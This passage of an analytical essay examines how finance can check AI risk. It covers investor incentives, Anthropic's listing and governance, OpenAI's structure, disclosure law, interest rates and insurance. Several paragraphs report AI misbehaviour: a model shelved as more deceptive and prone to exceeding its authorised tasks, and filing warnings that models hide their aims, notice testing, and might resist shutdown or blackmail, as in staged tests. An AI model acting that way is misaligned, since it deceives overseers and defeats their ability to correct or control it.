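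| Liquidity rules that assume faster withdrawals | In late 2025, regulators were considering changes because of online banking |
| Broader circuit breakers that trigger more often | Many markets have circuit breakers, but not ones designed for AI |
| Insider trading rules that cover AI | Current rules apply to people and companies, and responsibility for an AI's trades is unclear |
| Faster central bank lending to more kinds of firms | The Bank of England opened a facility for some non-banks in January 2025 |
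| Labels on financial products that use AI | A proposal |
| Making AI suppliers bear some of the risk | A proposal, and most suppliers are outside the EU |
| Checks that firms understand the AI they use | A proposal, modelled on existing checks on bank managers |
| More staff and computing for supervisors | The European Central Bank uses AI to search and sort documents |

Requiring careless banks to hold extra capital could be useful soon, because it needs no new law. The EU's standard capital requirement for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and failed systems, depends on the size of a bank's business. A bank with a business indicator of €1 billion, roughly a measure of its income, needs €120 million of capital for this risk whether it uses no AI or lets AI agents make payments unsupervised. A supervisor could ask for more from a bank that uses unsupervised agents,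 but would have to guess how much because there are few past losses from agents to go by.

Labelling funds that use AI would do less for financial stability than having them report confidentially to the supervisor which model they use. A label would not show investors whether 50 other funds use the same model. A confidential report would also not reveal a fund's methods to competitors.

Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools are probably sufficient if authorities adjust them. But they also write that concentrated AI suppliers, similar models and more cyberattacks may require fundamental changes to bank regulation. For similar models, the second judgement seems more accurate, because more capital helps each bank survive a loss but does not stop many banks from selling the same bonds on the same day.

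## Do investors push AI developers towards safety or away from it?

Investors have more reason to push AI developers towards speed than towards safety, because shareholders keep the profits from a risky model while outsiders bear most of the harm if it causes a disaster. Funds that own shares in nearly every company have reason to want more caution but have done little about it. At Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, outside shareholders could not force a change in either direction, because the founders and a trust control the important votes.

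### Why shareholders may accept too much risk

Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, perhaps by releasing a model that helps criminals shut down power grids. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Limited liability caps the owners' losses at the $10 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm.

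Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 million a year and halve the risk. Society would save $500 million a year and the owners would save $5 million, so the measure would leave the owners $95 million worse off. Shareholders who care only about their returns would vote against it even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk.

The argument is weaker for a developer as valuable as Anthropic, which ended its first day of trading worth about $1.27 trillion. If the same disaster wiped out the company, its owners would expect to lose $1.27 billion a year, which is more than the expected harm. Limited liability would distort their choices only for even larger disasters. They would still have little reason to worry about harm that nobody could trace to the company. A more valuable developer also has more to gain from moving fast. If releasing a model three months early added 1% to Anthropic's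 value, the owners would gain $12.7 billion, ten times their expected yearly loss.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly argues that the normal rules of company law protect outsiders less as the harm to them grows, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Customers can protect themselves by refusing a bad contract, but this option isn't open to people who have never dealt with the company.

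### Investors who own the whole market

Many large investors own shares in almost every listed company, often through index funds. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $1 billion and saves other firms $3 billion, perhaps by preventing cyberattacks. An investor whose only holding is 5% of the developer loses $50 million. One who owns 5% of every company also loses that $50 million but gains $150 million on the other shares, for a net gain of $100 million.

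Such an investor also has less reason to care which developer wins. If a pause moved $5 billion of profit from one developer to another, an investor with 5% of both would lose nothing. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that caution at one or two developers would achieve little, because rivals would rush to take the business they gave up. So in theory, these investors should be the ones to ask all developers to slow down together.

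The $100 million belongs to the index fund's investors, not its manager. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $50,000, too little to hire even one AI safety specialist. Rival funds that own the same shares would gain just as much without doing any work.

Much of the harm also falls outside the portfolio. If the measure saved the public $3 billion but only $500 million of that went to other listed companies, the investor with 5% of every listed company would lose $25 million. And these funds own the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from the AI boom, so a slowdown could cost them more than the accidents it prevented would have.

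Pushing for safety also carries legal risks. Directors usually owe their duties to their own company and its shareholders, so a board may doubt that it can spend $1 billion to save other companies $3 billion. A fund that asked several developers to slow down could be sued for organising a cartel. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest fund managers, alleging that they had used their stakes in coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025.

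### What shareholder pressure has achieved

There is little sign that shareholder votes have changed how the leading developers train or release their models. Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but in the United States most of these votes are only advisory. Proposals about AI drew fairly strong support at first. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple backed a proposal asking the company to report how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed.

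American regulators then made it harder for investors to apply this kind of pressure. In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor with more than 5% of a company could face heavier disclosure duties if it pressed managers to change a policy, for example by threatening to vote against directors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the change. That November, SEC staff stopped reviewing most requests from companies to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot for the 2026 proxy season, which gave companies more freedom to exclude them.

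Some large investors have written policies on AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, published its expectations in 2023, including board oversight of AI. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, added AI to its guidelines for 2025. It may recommend votes against directors whose poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, so harm to the public counts only if it also harms shareholders. BlackRock and Vanguard have voted against nearly all environmental and social proposals in recent years.

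Even a popular proposal can fail if a founder controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, so if he opposed a proposal that won 60% of everyone else's votes, it would get only 24%. Shareholders couldn't make Meta act on children's safety, for example. The company resisted for years when they tried to raise the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

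### Anthropic's listing

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. With another $26 billion from a private share sale, it was the largest listing on record, and investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

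Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly even though the company had warned them that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. They may have accepted lower profits for the sake of safety, but it seems more likely that they expected safety to cost very little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's pre-listing SEC filing, concludes that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

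Anthropic also plans to spend $900 billion on computing by 2045, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Head Topics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO* reports that about $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which would be $67 billion over a year. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to cover its computing bills and other expenses, and each new model helps it grow.

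Some of the new shareholders also sell to Anthropic, which gives them another reason to want it to grow. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's main hardware and data-centre suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, led the $26 billion private sale. If Anthropic trained fewer or smaller models, these companies could lose money both on their shares and on the chips and computing they sell to it.

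### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. Whether they do depends largely on who can appoint and remove them.

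Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The other 50.1% belong to a single Class F share, which the seven co-founders control through a company called Founder LLC. This share carries no right to profits, and issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce its voting power. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

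The founders still have a large financial interest in the share price. Together they own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 13% of the company. At the first day's closing price, each founder's stake was worth about $23.6 billion. They have pledged to donate 80%, which would leave each with about $4.7 billion. If the share price halved, each would keep over $2 billion less.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the trust needs further approval for one of its seats. The trust also has not always used its full power. In early October, one of its four seats was empty, so the board was evenly split between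 the trust's directors and the others. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trust can't order Anthropic to stop a release, because it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. The policy requires the board and the trust to approve the risk report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks other companies already create. In other cases, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors, or replace them with people who would overrule the chief executive.

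Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could then overrule the trust. This is a change from 2023, when Anthropic explained that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presented that override as a protection for shareholders.

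Fried and Reiter see good reasons for an override. They compare the trust to the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The board had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. An AI trust could make a similar mistake, for example by blocking a release and driving the company's best safety researchers to a less careful rival.

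But the override weakens the trust when the public would need it most, which is when the founders and staff want to release a dangerous model. Employees who own valuable shares may side with the founders. Ordinary shareholders couldn't easily defend the trust in court either. Sharma reports that they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before they could sue to enforce its terms, which would cost tens of billions of dollars at Anthropic's current value.

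The structure therefore does more to protect cautious managers from impatient investors than to protect the public if managers are reckless. If the founders decided to delay a model for a year, outside shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't replace the board. This may change once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so even a hostile majority of shareholders would need time to replace the directors whom shareholders elect.

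### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic is more guarded in its filing. According to Mowshowitz, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but expects the rest of the slowdown to apply to the whole industry. In the filing, Anthropic also describes AI that helps build better AI as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

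On the day of the listing, Amodei made a broader promise that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This doesn't strictly contradict the filing, because Anthropic could hold back one model that failed its tests while still trying to build the next one before its rivals do. But the filing is probably the better guide to its plans, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

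Anthropic can afford to delay a launch. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If such a delay cost Anthropic a third of its third-quarter revenue, it would lose $5.6 billion. The Irish Times puts the company's cash after the listing at about $230 billion, so the delay would use less than 3% of that cash.

The larger cost would come from customers who switched to a rival and stayed there. Neither the founders' votes nor its cash protects the company from that loss, so competition would probably discourage a long pause more than shareholders would. Only an agreement or law covering all the leading developers would remove that pressure.

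### How OpenAI differs

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The table compares the two companies, drawing mainly on Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, and on Fried and Reiter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body that protects the mission | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
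| Directors it can appoint and remove | Four of seven | All |
| Its financial stake in the company | None | 26% |
| Power to stop a release | Indirect, except for some risk reports | Direct, through its safety committee |
| Who can overrule it | Founders and employees together | Investors cannot |

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this power in an agreement with California's attorney general, so the company can't simply drop it when a delay becomes expensive. If the committee doesn't intervene, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision.

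The foundation's independence is more doubtful, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board and it has a financial interest in the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in its value would cost the foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. Two of the foundation's directors are more detached from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, doesn't sit on the company's board, and Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, attends the company board's meetings without a vote.

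OpenAI's history shows that employees and investors can defeat a board even when it has the legal authority to act. On 17 November 2023, the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors objected, employees revolted, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the firing, rather than concerns about AI safety, so the case is little evidence of whether the directors had judged AI risks correctly.

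A stock market listing could test OpenAI's structure again. Fried told Fortune (2026) in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if the structure kept the company from listing at a good price. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. Anthropic's listing weakens the case for such a request, because investors rushed to buy shares in a company they couldn't control.

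### Which way has the pressure gone?

Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown doesn't seem to have frightened investors for long. Axios reported in December that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX had backed the call. The Nasdaq didn't peak until 6 October, more than three weeks after the essay, though technology shares should have fallen if investors had expected the call to make these companies buy far fewer chips.

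This is weak evidence that investors welcomed a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't listed at the time, and a fall in chip shares may not show up in a broad index. Investors may also have doubted that the slowdown would happen, since it depended on competitors and governments acting together. Investors reacted more clearly to slower growth. Mowshowitz writes that estimates of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter results, although its revenue had grown by 45% in three months.

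Commercial pressure doesn't always stop a developer from holding back a model over safety concerns. In September, while competing for customers and considering a listing, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

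The decision may also have been good business, because a company that lets an AI agent handle its invoices doesn't want one that exceeds its authority or lies about what it has done. OpenAI also kept the delay short by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer would have less commercial reason to hold back a model that customers loved but that could help a terrorist build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who had never paid for it.

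On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause even if other developers did not. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. On the day of the listing, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq in New York, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

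Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary came the next day. He didn't present it as a reply to the statement, and it didn't restore the commitments that Anthropic had dropped. Despite the criticism, Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned price range. Investors could agree with the whole statement and still expect to make money, because the first company to build self-improving AI may be very profitable for its shareholders until something goes wrong.

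## Can disclosure and market prices reveal AI risk?

Disclosure rules made Anthropic describe the dangers of its technology at length, but did not make it estimate how likely or large they are. Share prices reflect only the harm a company's owners expect to bear. Long-term interest rates could in theory reflect the danger to everyone, but even an alarming forecast might move them by less than one percentage point.

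### What securities law requires

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must file a prospectus with the SEC describing its business, finances and main risks. The prospectus must include anything "material", meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors then adjust the price they will pay. If a company with a billion shares reveals a lawsuit that has a 20% chance of costing it $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion, and the shares should fall by about $2 each.

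The SEC does not judge whether a company's shares are a good investment, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its filing that no regulator had approved its shares or vouched for the document's accuracy. But SEC staff ask questions before a sale, and companies often add information in response, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version, then filled it in on 2 November with about $320 billion of obligations. It separately put its total commitments, including those signed after 30 September, at $895.4 billion.

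Lawsuits give companies a strong reason to be truthful. Suppose a developer hides a failed safety test and sells 980 million shares at $83, and the price drops to $60 when the truth comes out. Buyers could sue for up to $23 a share, or $22.5 billion in total, generally without having to prove the company meant to mislead them. An executive who talks about AI danger in an interview takes much less legal risk. The State of AI drew this contrast before the listing.

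The weakness of disclosure law is that it protects investors, not the public. Suppose the failed test meant that a model could cause $500 billion of harm to outsiders, but the developer expected to pay only $50 million of it. If the company were worth $1.27 trillion, that payment would be 0.004% of its value. Its lawyers could reasonably conclude that it did not need to tell investors.

### What Anthropic told investors

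Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the warnings about misalignment. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure alignment may decline because models have become better at hiding their aims.

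Anthropic also warns that future models might resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail, but it does not present this as a description of Claude today, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Such wording can be legally risky. In 2023, an appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic's models have blackmailed people in staged tests, though the company has not reported it in ordinary use.

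Anthropic says attackers may get around its safeguards against misuse, or staff may disable them by accident. It also cites a case from September 2025, when Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against about 30 targets and broke into a few of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The third danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* reports that Claude already writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code base. A flaw could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", in the words of the filing quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. New models could also arrive too fast for Anthropic to test them properly.

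This part of the filing changed quickly. Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions if AI dramatically accelerates its progress, which means roughly doubling the normal pace. On 2 November the company told investors that it might "imminently" reach this threshold, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. By 10 November it was treating the threshold as met, according to a Romanian news article, Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). Investors therefore had this information nine days before trading began, and disclosure law is meant to produce such prompt updates.

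However, press accounts of the risk section mention no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it might harm, even though investors can read Anthropic's computing commitments to the nearest $100 million. A September draft also gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Separately, Anthropic said that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing during one sample week in July. Some of the missing information is hard to obtain because, as Anthropic acknowledged in the draft, models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what any test can prove.

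Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, so that nobody seems responsible for it. The warnings did not deter buyers, but the price they paid is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. If AI doubles the speed of Anthropic's research, the company may lose control of its models, but it may also have better products to sell next year. Disclosing the faster research could therefore raise the share price.

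### Would a second prospectus help?

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to people other than its investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, compares the filing with a register of AI harms that he compiled with Oxfam. The register has 103 entries, including people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on AI. In its risk section, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. In the statement Chakravorti proposes, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it.

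A comparison with the register is not entirely fair to Anthropic, because the Dutch case, for example, did not involve its models. Long warnings are a larger problem, because they protect the company more than they inform the reader. American courts often dismiss lawsuits over a forecast that went wrong if the company gave specific warnings alongside it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every possible risk, but little reason to say which ones matter most. Reading all 69,800 words would take almost five hours at a normal speed. The reader would learn that both human extinction and the loss of key staff could hurt Anthropic, but not how likely either was.

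A second prospectus could easily become another 70,000 words of the same kind. Anthropic already warns investors that its public statements about AI risk could be used against it in court, so it would have a reason to keep any new statements vague. If the second prospectus carried no legal liability, it might become advertising. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce its duty to those people.

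A short statement with the same few measurements every year would be more useful. For example, it could report how often agents exceeded their permissions per million tasks and what share of those cases the company's monitoring caught. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports are a partial example. In one, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It later raised its rating for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Webull. The change is informative, but "low" could mean one chance in 100 or one in 100,000.

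### Standard disclosures and investor due diligence

If every developer chose its own measurements, investors could not compare them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, therefore propose standard disclosures for the whole industry. They use a simple formula for what a risky investment is worth:

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − λ × σ(*X*)

*E*(*X*) is the expected return, σ(*X*) measures how widely the results could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose two developers each expect a profit of $10 billion, but σ is $4 billion for the careful one and $8 billion for the careless one. If λ is 0.5, the careful developer is worth $8 billion and the careless one $6 billion. Investors who cannot tell them apart might value both at $7 billion, undervaluing the careful developer by $1 billion and overvaluing the careless one by the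 same amount.

Tomei and colleagues list seven areas to standardise: data and privacy, energy use, the allocation of computing power, how a model is meant to behave, how well people can explain its inner workings, open-source practices, and tests that try to make it misbehave. If developers' disclosures were comparable, a pension fund could do better due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money. It might find that one developer uses 6% of its research computing for safety and another uses 1%, and ask the second to explain the difference or accept a lower price.

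Tomei and colleagues' case study for due diligence is BP's 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and eventually cost the company more than $60 billion. An investor who had asked hard questions about well safety could have avoided a large loss. But the spill was so expensive for shareholders because American law made BP pay for much of the damage. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that *E*(*X*) includes harm to outsiders only if somebody adds it, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Standard disclosures could help investors tell careful developers from careless ones, but would not make investors care about losses that fall on other people.

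Developers could also game the measurements. If investors rewarded developers for using a high share of their computing on safety research, a developer could report its best week or relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. Someone independent would have to check the figures, and whoever pays for the check could influence the result.

### The warning from credit ratings

Before 2008, investors relied on credit rating agencies to judge mortgage bonds that were too complicated for most of them to analyse. The banks that created the bonds chose and paid the agencies. If one agency refused to give a bond the top rating, AAA, the bank could hire another.

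The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities. The fees were one cause of the bad ratings. Another was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, so they underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

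Both problems could be worse for AI safety ratings. Rating agencies had thousands of customers, whereas an AI rater might have only five. If each paid $10 million a year, failing one developer's model could cost the rater a fifth of its income. The agencies also had decades of data on corporate defaults, while nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Investors could pay for the ratings instead, but each would prefer to use ratings that others had paid for. It might be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the raters. Congress considered a similar system for some bond ratings in 2010, but the SEC never introduced it.

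### What interest rates could reveal

Share prices leave out most of the harm to the public, but long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, might include it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that these rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People have less reason to save if they expect to be four times as rich in 20 years, or to be dead by then. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest.

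The argument rests on a standard equation for how people divide their consumption between now and later:

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people consume more. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

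With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5%, no extinction risk and a γ of 1, the real rate is 2.5%. If people were certain of 10% growth, it would be 11%. People are rarely that certain about AI, so the table applies the same equation to a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end. In the boom, growth stays at 1.5% for ten years and then jumps to 10%.

| What investors expect | 30-year real rate |
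|---|---|
| Normal growth | 2.5% |
| 10% chance of a boom | 2.8% |
| 50% chance of a boom | 4.3% |
| Certain boom | 8.2% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 30 years | 2.9% |
| 25% chance of extinction within 30 years | 3.5% |

A 50% chance of a boom raises the rate by less than a third as much as a guaranteed boom would. People value the bond mainly because they will need its payment if the boom never comes, so that case affects the price most.

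Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher long-term real rates tended to grow faster, as the equation predicts. The evidence on extinction is more limited. They cite research on saving and the risk of death, including work by the economist Joel Slemrod, who found in the 1980s that Americans saved less when the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of nuclear danger, was closer to midnight.

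In an early version from January 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy or end humanity within 30 years. At the time, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5%, and by late 2025 the yield had risen to roughly 2.6%. Real rates may well be higher now, given the ECB's November warning about high government borrowing costs. But those costs include compensation for expected inflation, and nothing suggests that real rates are near 8%.

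In the September draft, Anthropic argued that AI could change the economy more profoundly than electricity or industrialisation did. Bond investors do not seem to expect this. Valuing Anthropic at more than $1 trillion is consistent with their view, because a company can be worth that much in an economy that grows by 2% a year.

### Can anyone read the signal?

Many other forces move interest rates. The 30-year real yield rose from below zero at the end of 2021 to about 1.5% in January 2023, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation. That rise was about twice the one shown in the table for a 25% chance of extinction. Government deficits also push rates up, as does heavy borrowing to build data centres, even if the lenders expect nothing extraordinary from AI.

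Looking at short periods around AI news avoids some of this noise. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and found that long-term US yields fell, on average, after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields should have risen if each release made a boom or extinction seem more likely. But they had few releases to study, and fear of AI can also lower rates, because workers who expect to lose their jobs to it have a reason to save more.

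A government could not tell from even a clear rise in interest rates whether investors expected a boom or a disaster, because both push rates up. Share prices might help to separate the two, but shares in AI developers could rise even if investors expected a disaster, as long as they also expected large profits before it.

Another objection is that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end. Chow and colleagues reply that a trader doesn't have to wait for the end. If the 30-year real rate rises by one percentage point, the price of the bond in the table falls by about 26%, and a trader who has bet against it makes money immediately. This works only if other investors become worried early enough for the trader to spend the profit. If they notice the danger only a week before the disaster, the trader will have paid for the bet for years and gained almost nothing.

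People who expect extinction could also borrow and spend now, whatever other investors think, but lenders limit how much they can borrow, and few people would spend their retirement savings on a forecast that might be wrong. Real rates therefore probably understate the fear of extinction. This is less of a problem for measuring whether investors expect a boom, because they would be alive to enjoy their profits.

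Low real rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors do not see an enormous boom as almost certain, but much weaker evidence about how likely they think extinction is. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If every investor saw that same chance of it happening within 30 years, the long-term rate would be only 0.4 to 1 percentage point higher, and an ordinary change in inflation policy or government borrowing could easily hide the difference.

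## Can insurance and liability make AI developers pay for the risks they create?

Insurance and liability can make AI developers pay for harm that a court can trace to them, as long as the developers have the money. Both work much less well for disasters that would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. In 2026 even the leading developers have little insurance against harm from their own models, so insurers have little influence over how developers build those models.

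### How an insurer can reduce harm

Suppose a start-up worth $50 million runs AI agents that have a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. Limited liability caps its owners' losses at $50 million, so they expect to lose only $1 million a year. An insurer that covered the full $500 million would expect to lose $10 million a year and might charge $13 million. If a safety measure halved the risk, the premium could fall by $6.5 million, but uninsured owners would save only $500,000. The main argument for making insurance compulsory is that the owners would not choose to pay $13 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million.

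Besides setting the price, an insurer can refuse to sell a policy until the developer meets a safety standard, and it can send inspectors or test the model. It can also reject a claim if the developer was grossly negligent, which means extremely careless, such as by ignoring a known fault. Rejecting the claim punishes the developer, but victims may get nothing if the developer can't pay them.

Insurers may also fund safety research that developers neglect, because a company that insures a whole industry saves money whenever the research prevents an accident. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick isn't paid for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that is protected.

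The main danger is moral hazard. A fully insured developer loses nothing from an accident unless its premium rises afterwards, so it may take more risks. Insurers usually respond by making customers pay the first part of any loss. Trout, who now works at an AI insurance start-up, argues that insurance can still reduce harm if companies are already too careless without it. Trout thinks AI developers are too careless because they are racing each other and could not pay for a catastrophe.

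### Has insurance made other industries safer?

Two good examples support Trout's side. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not they were at fault. Insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

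But deaths in coal mines rose after states introduced the same laws, according to the economic historian Price Fishback. Miners worked out of sight of their supervisors, who couldn't easily stop them from taking risks once they knew they would get compensation. An insurer that can't see what a developer's agents are doing may have a similar problem.

The evidence on cars is also mixed. In 1959, American insurers set up an institute that later lobbied for airbags and rated how well cars protected people in crashes. Trout says this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but most of that fall came before the institute existed. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied data from American states for 1970 to 1998 and found that more car insurance led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

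Insurers can also cut their own losses without reducing harm. Trout writes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers hired by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. This lowered the company's legal risk but kept it from learning how to prevent the next attack. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

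Insurance seems to work best when the law makes clear who must pay and the insurer can observe how its customers behave. For AI, the law is still unclear, and insurers are only starting to test models.

### Who insures AI in 2026?

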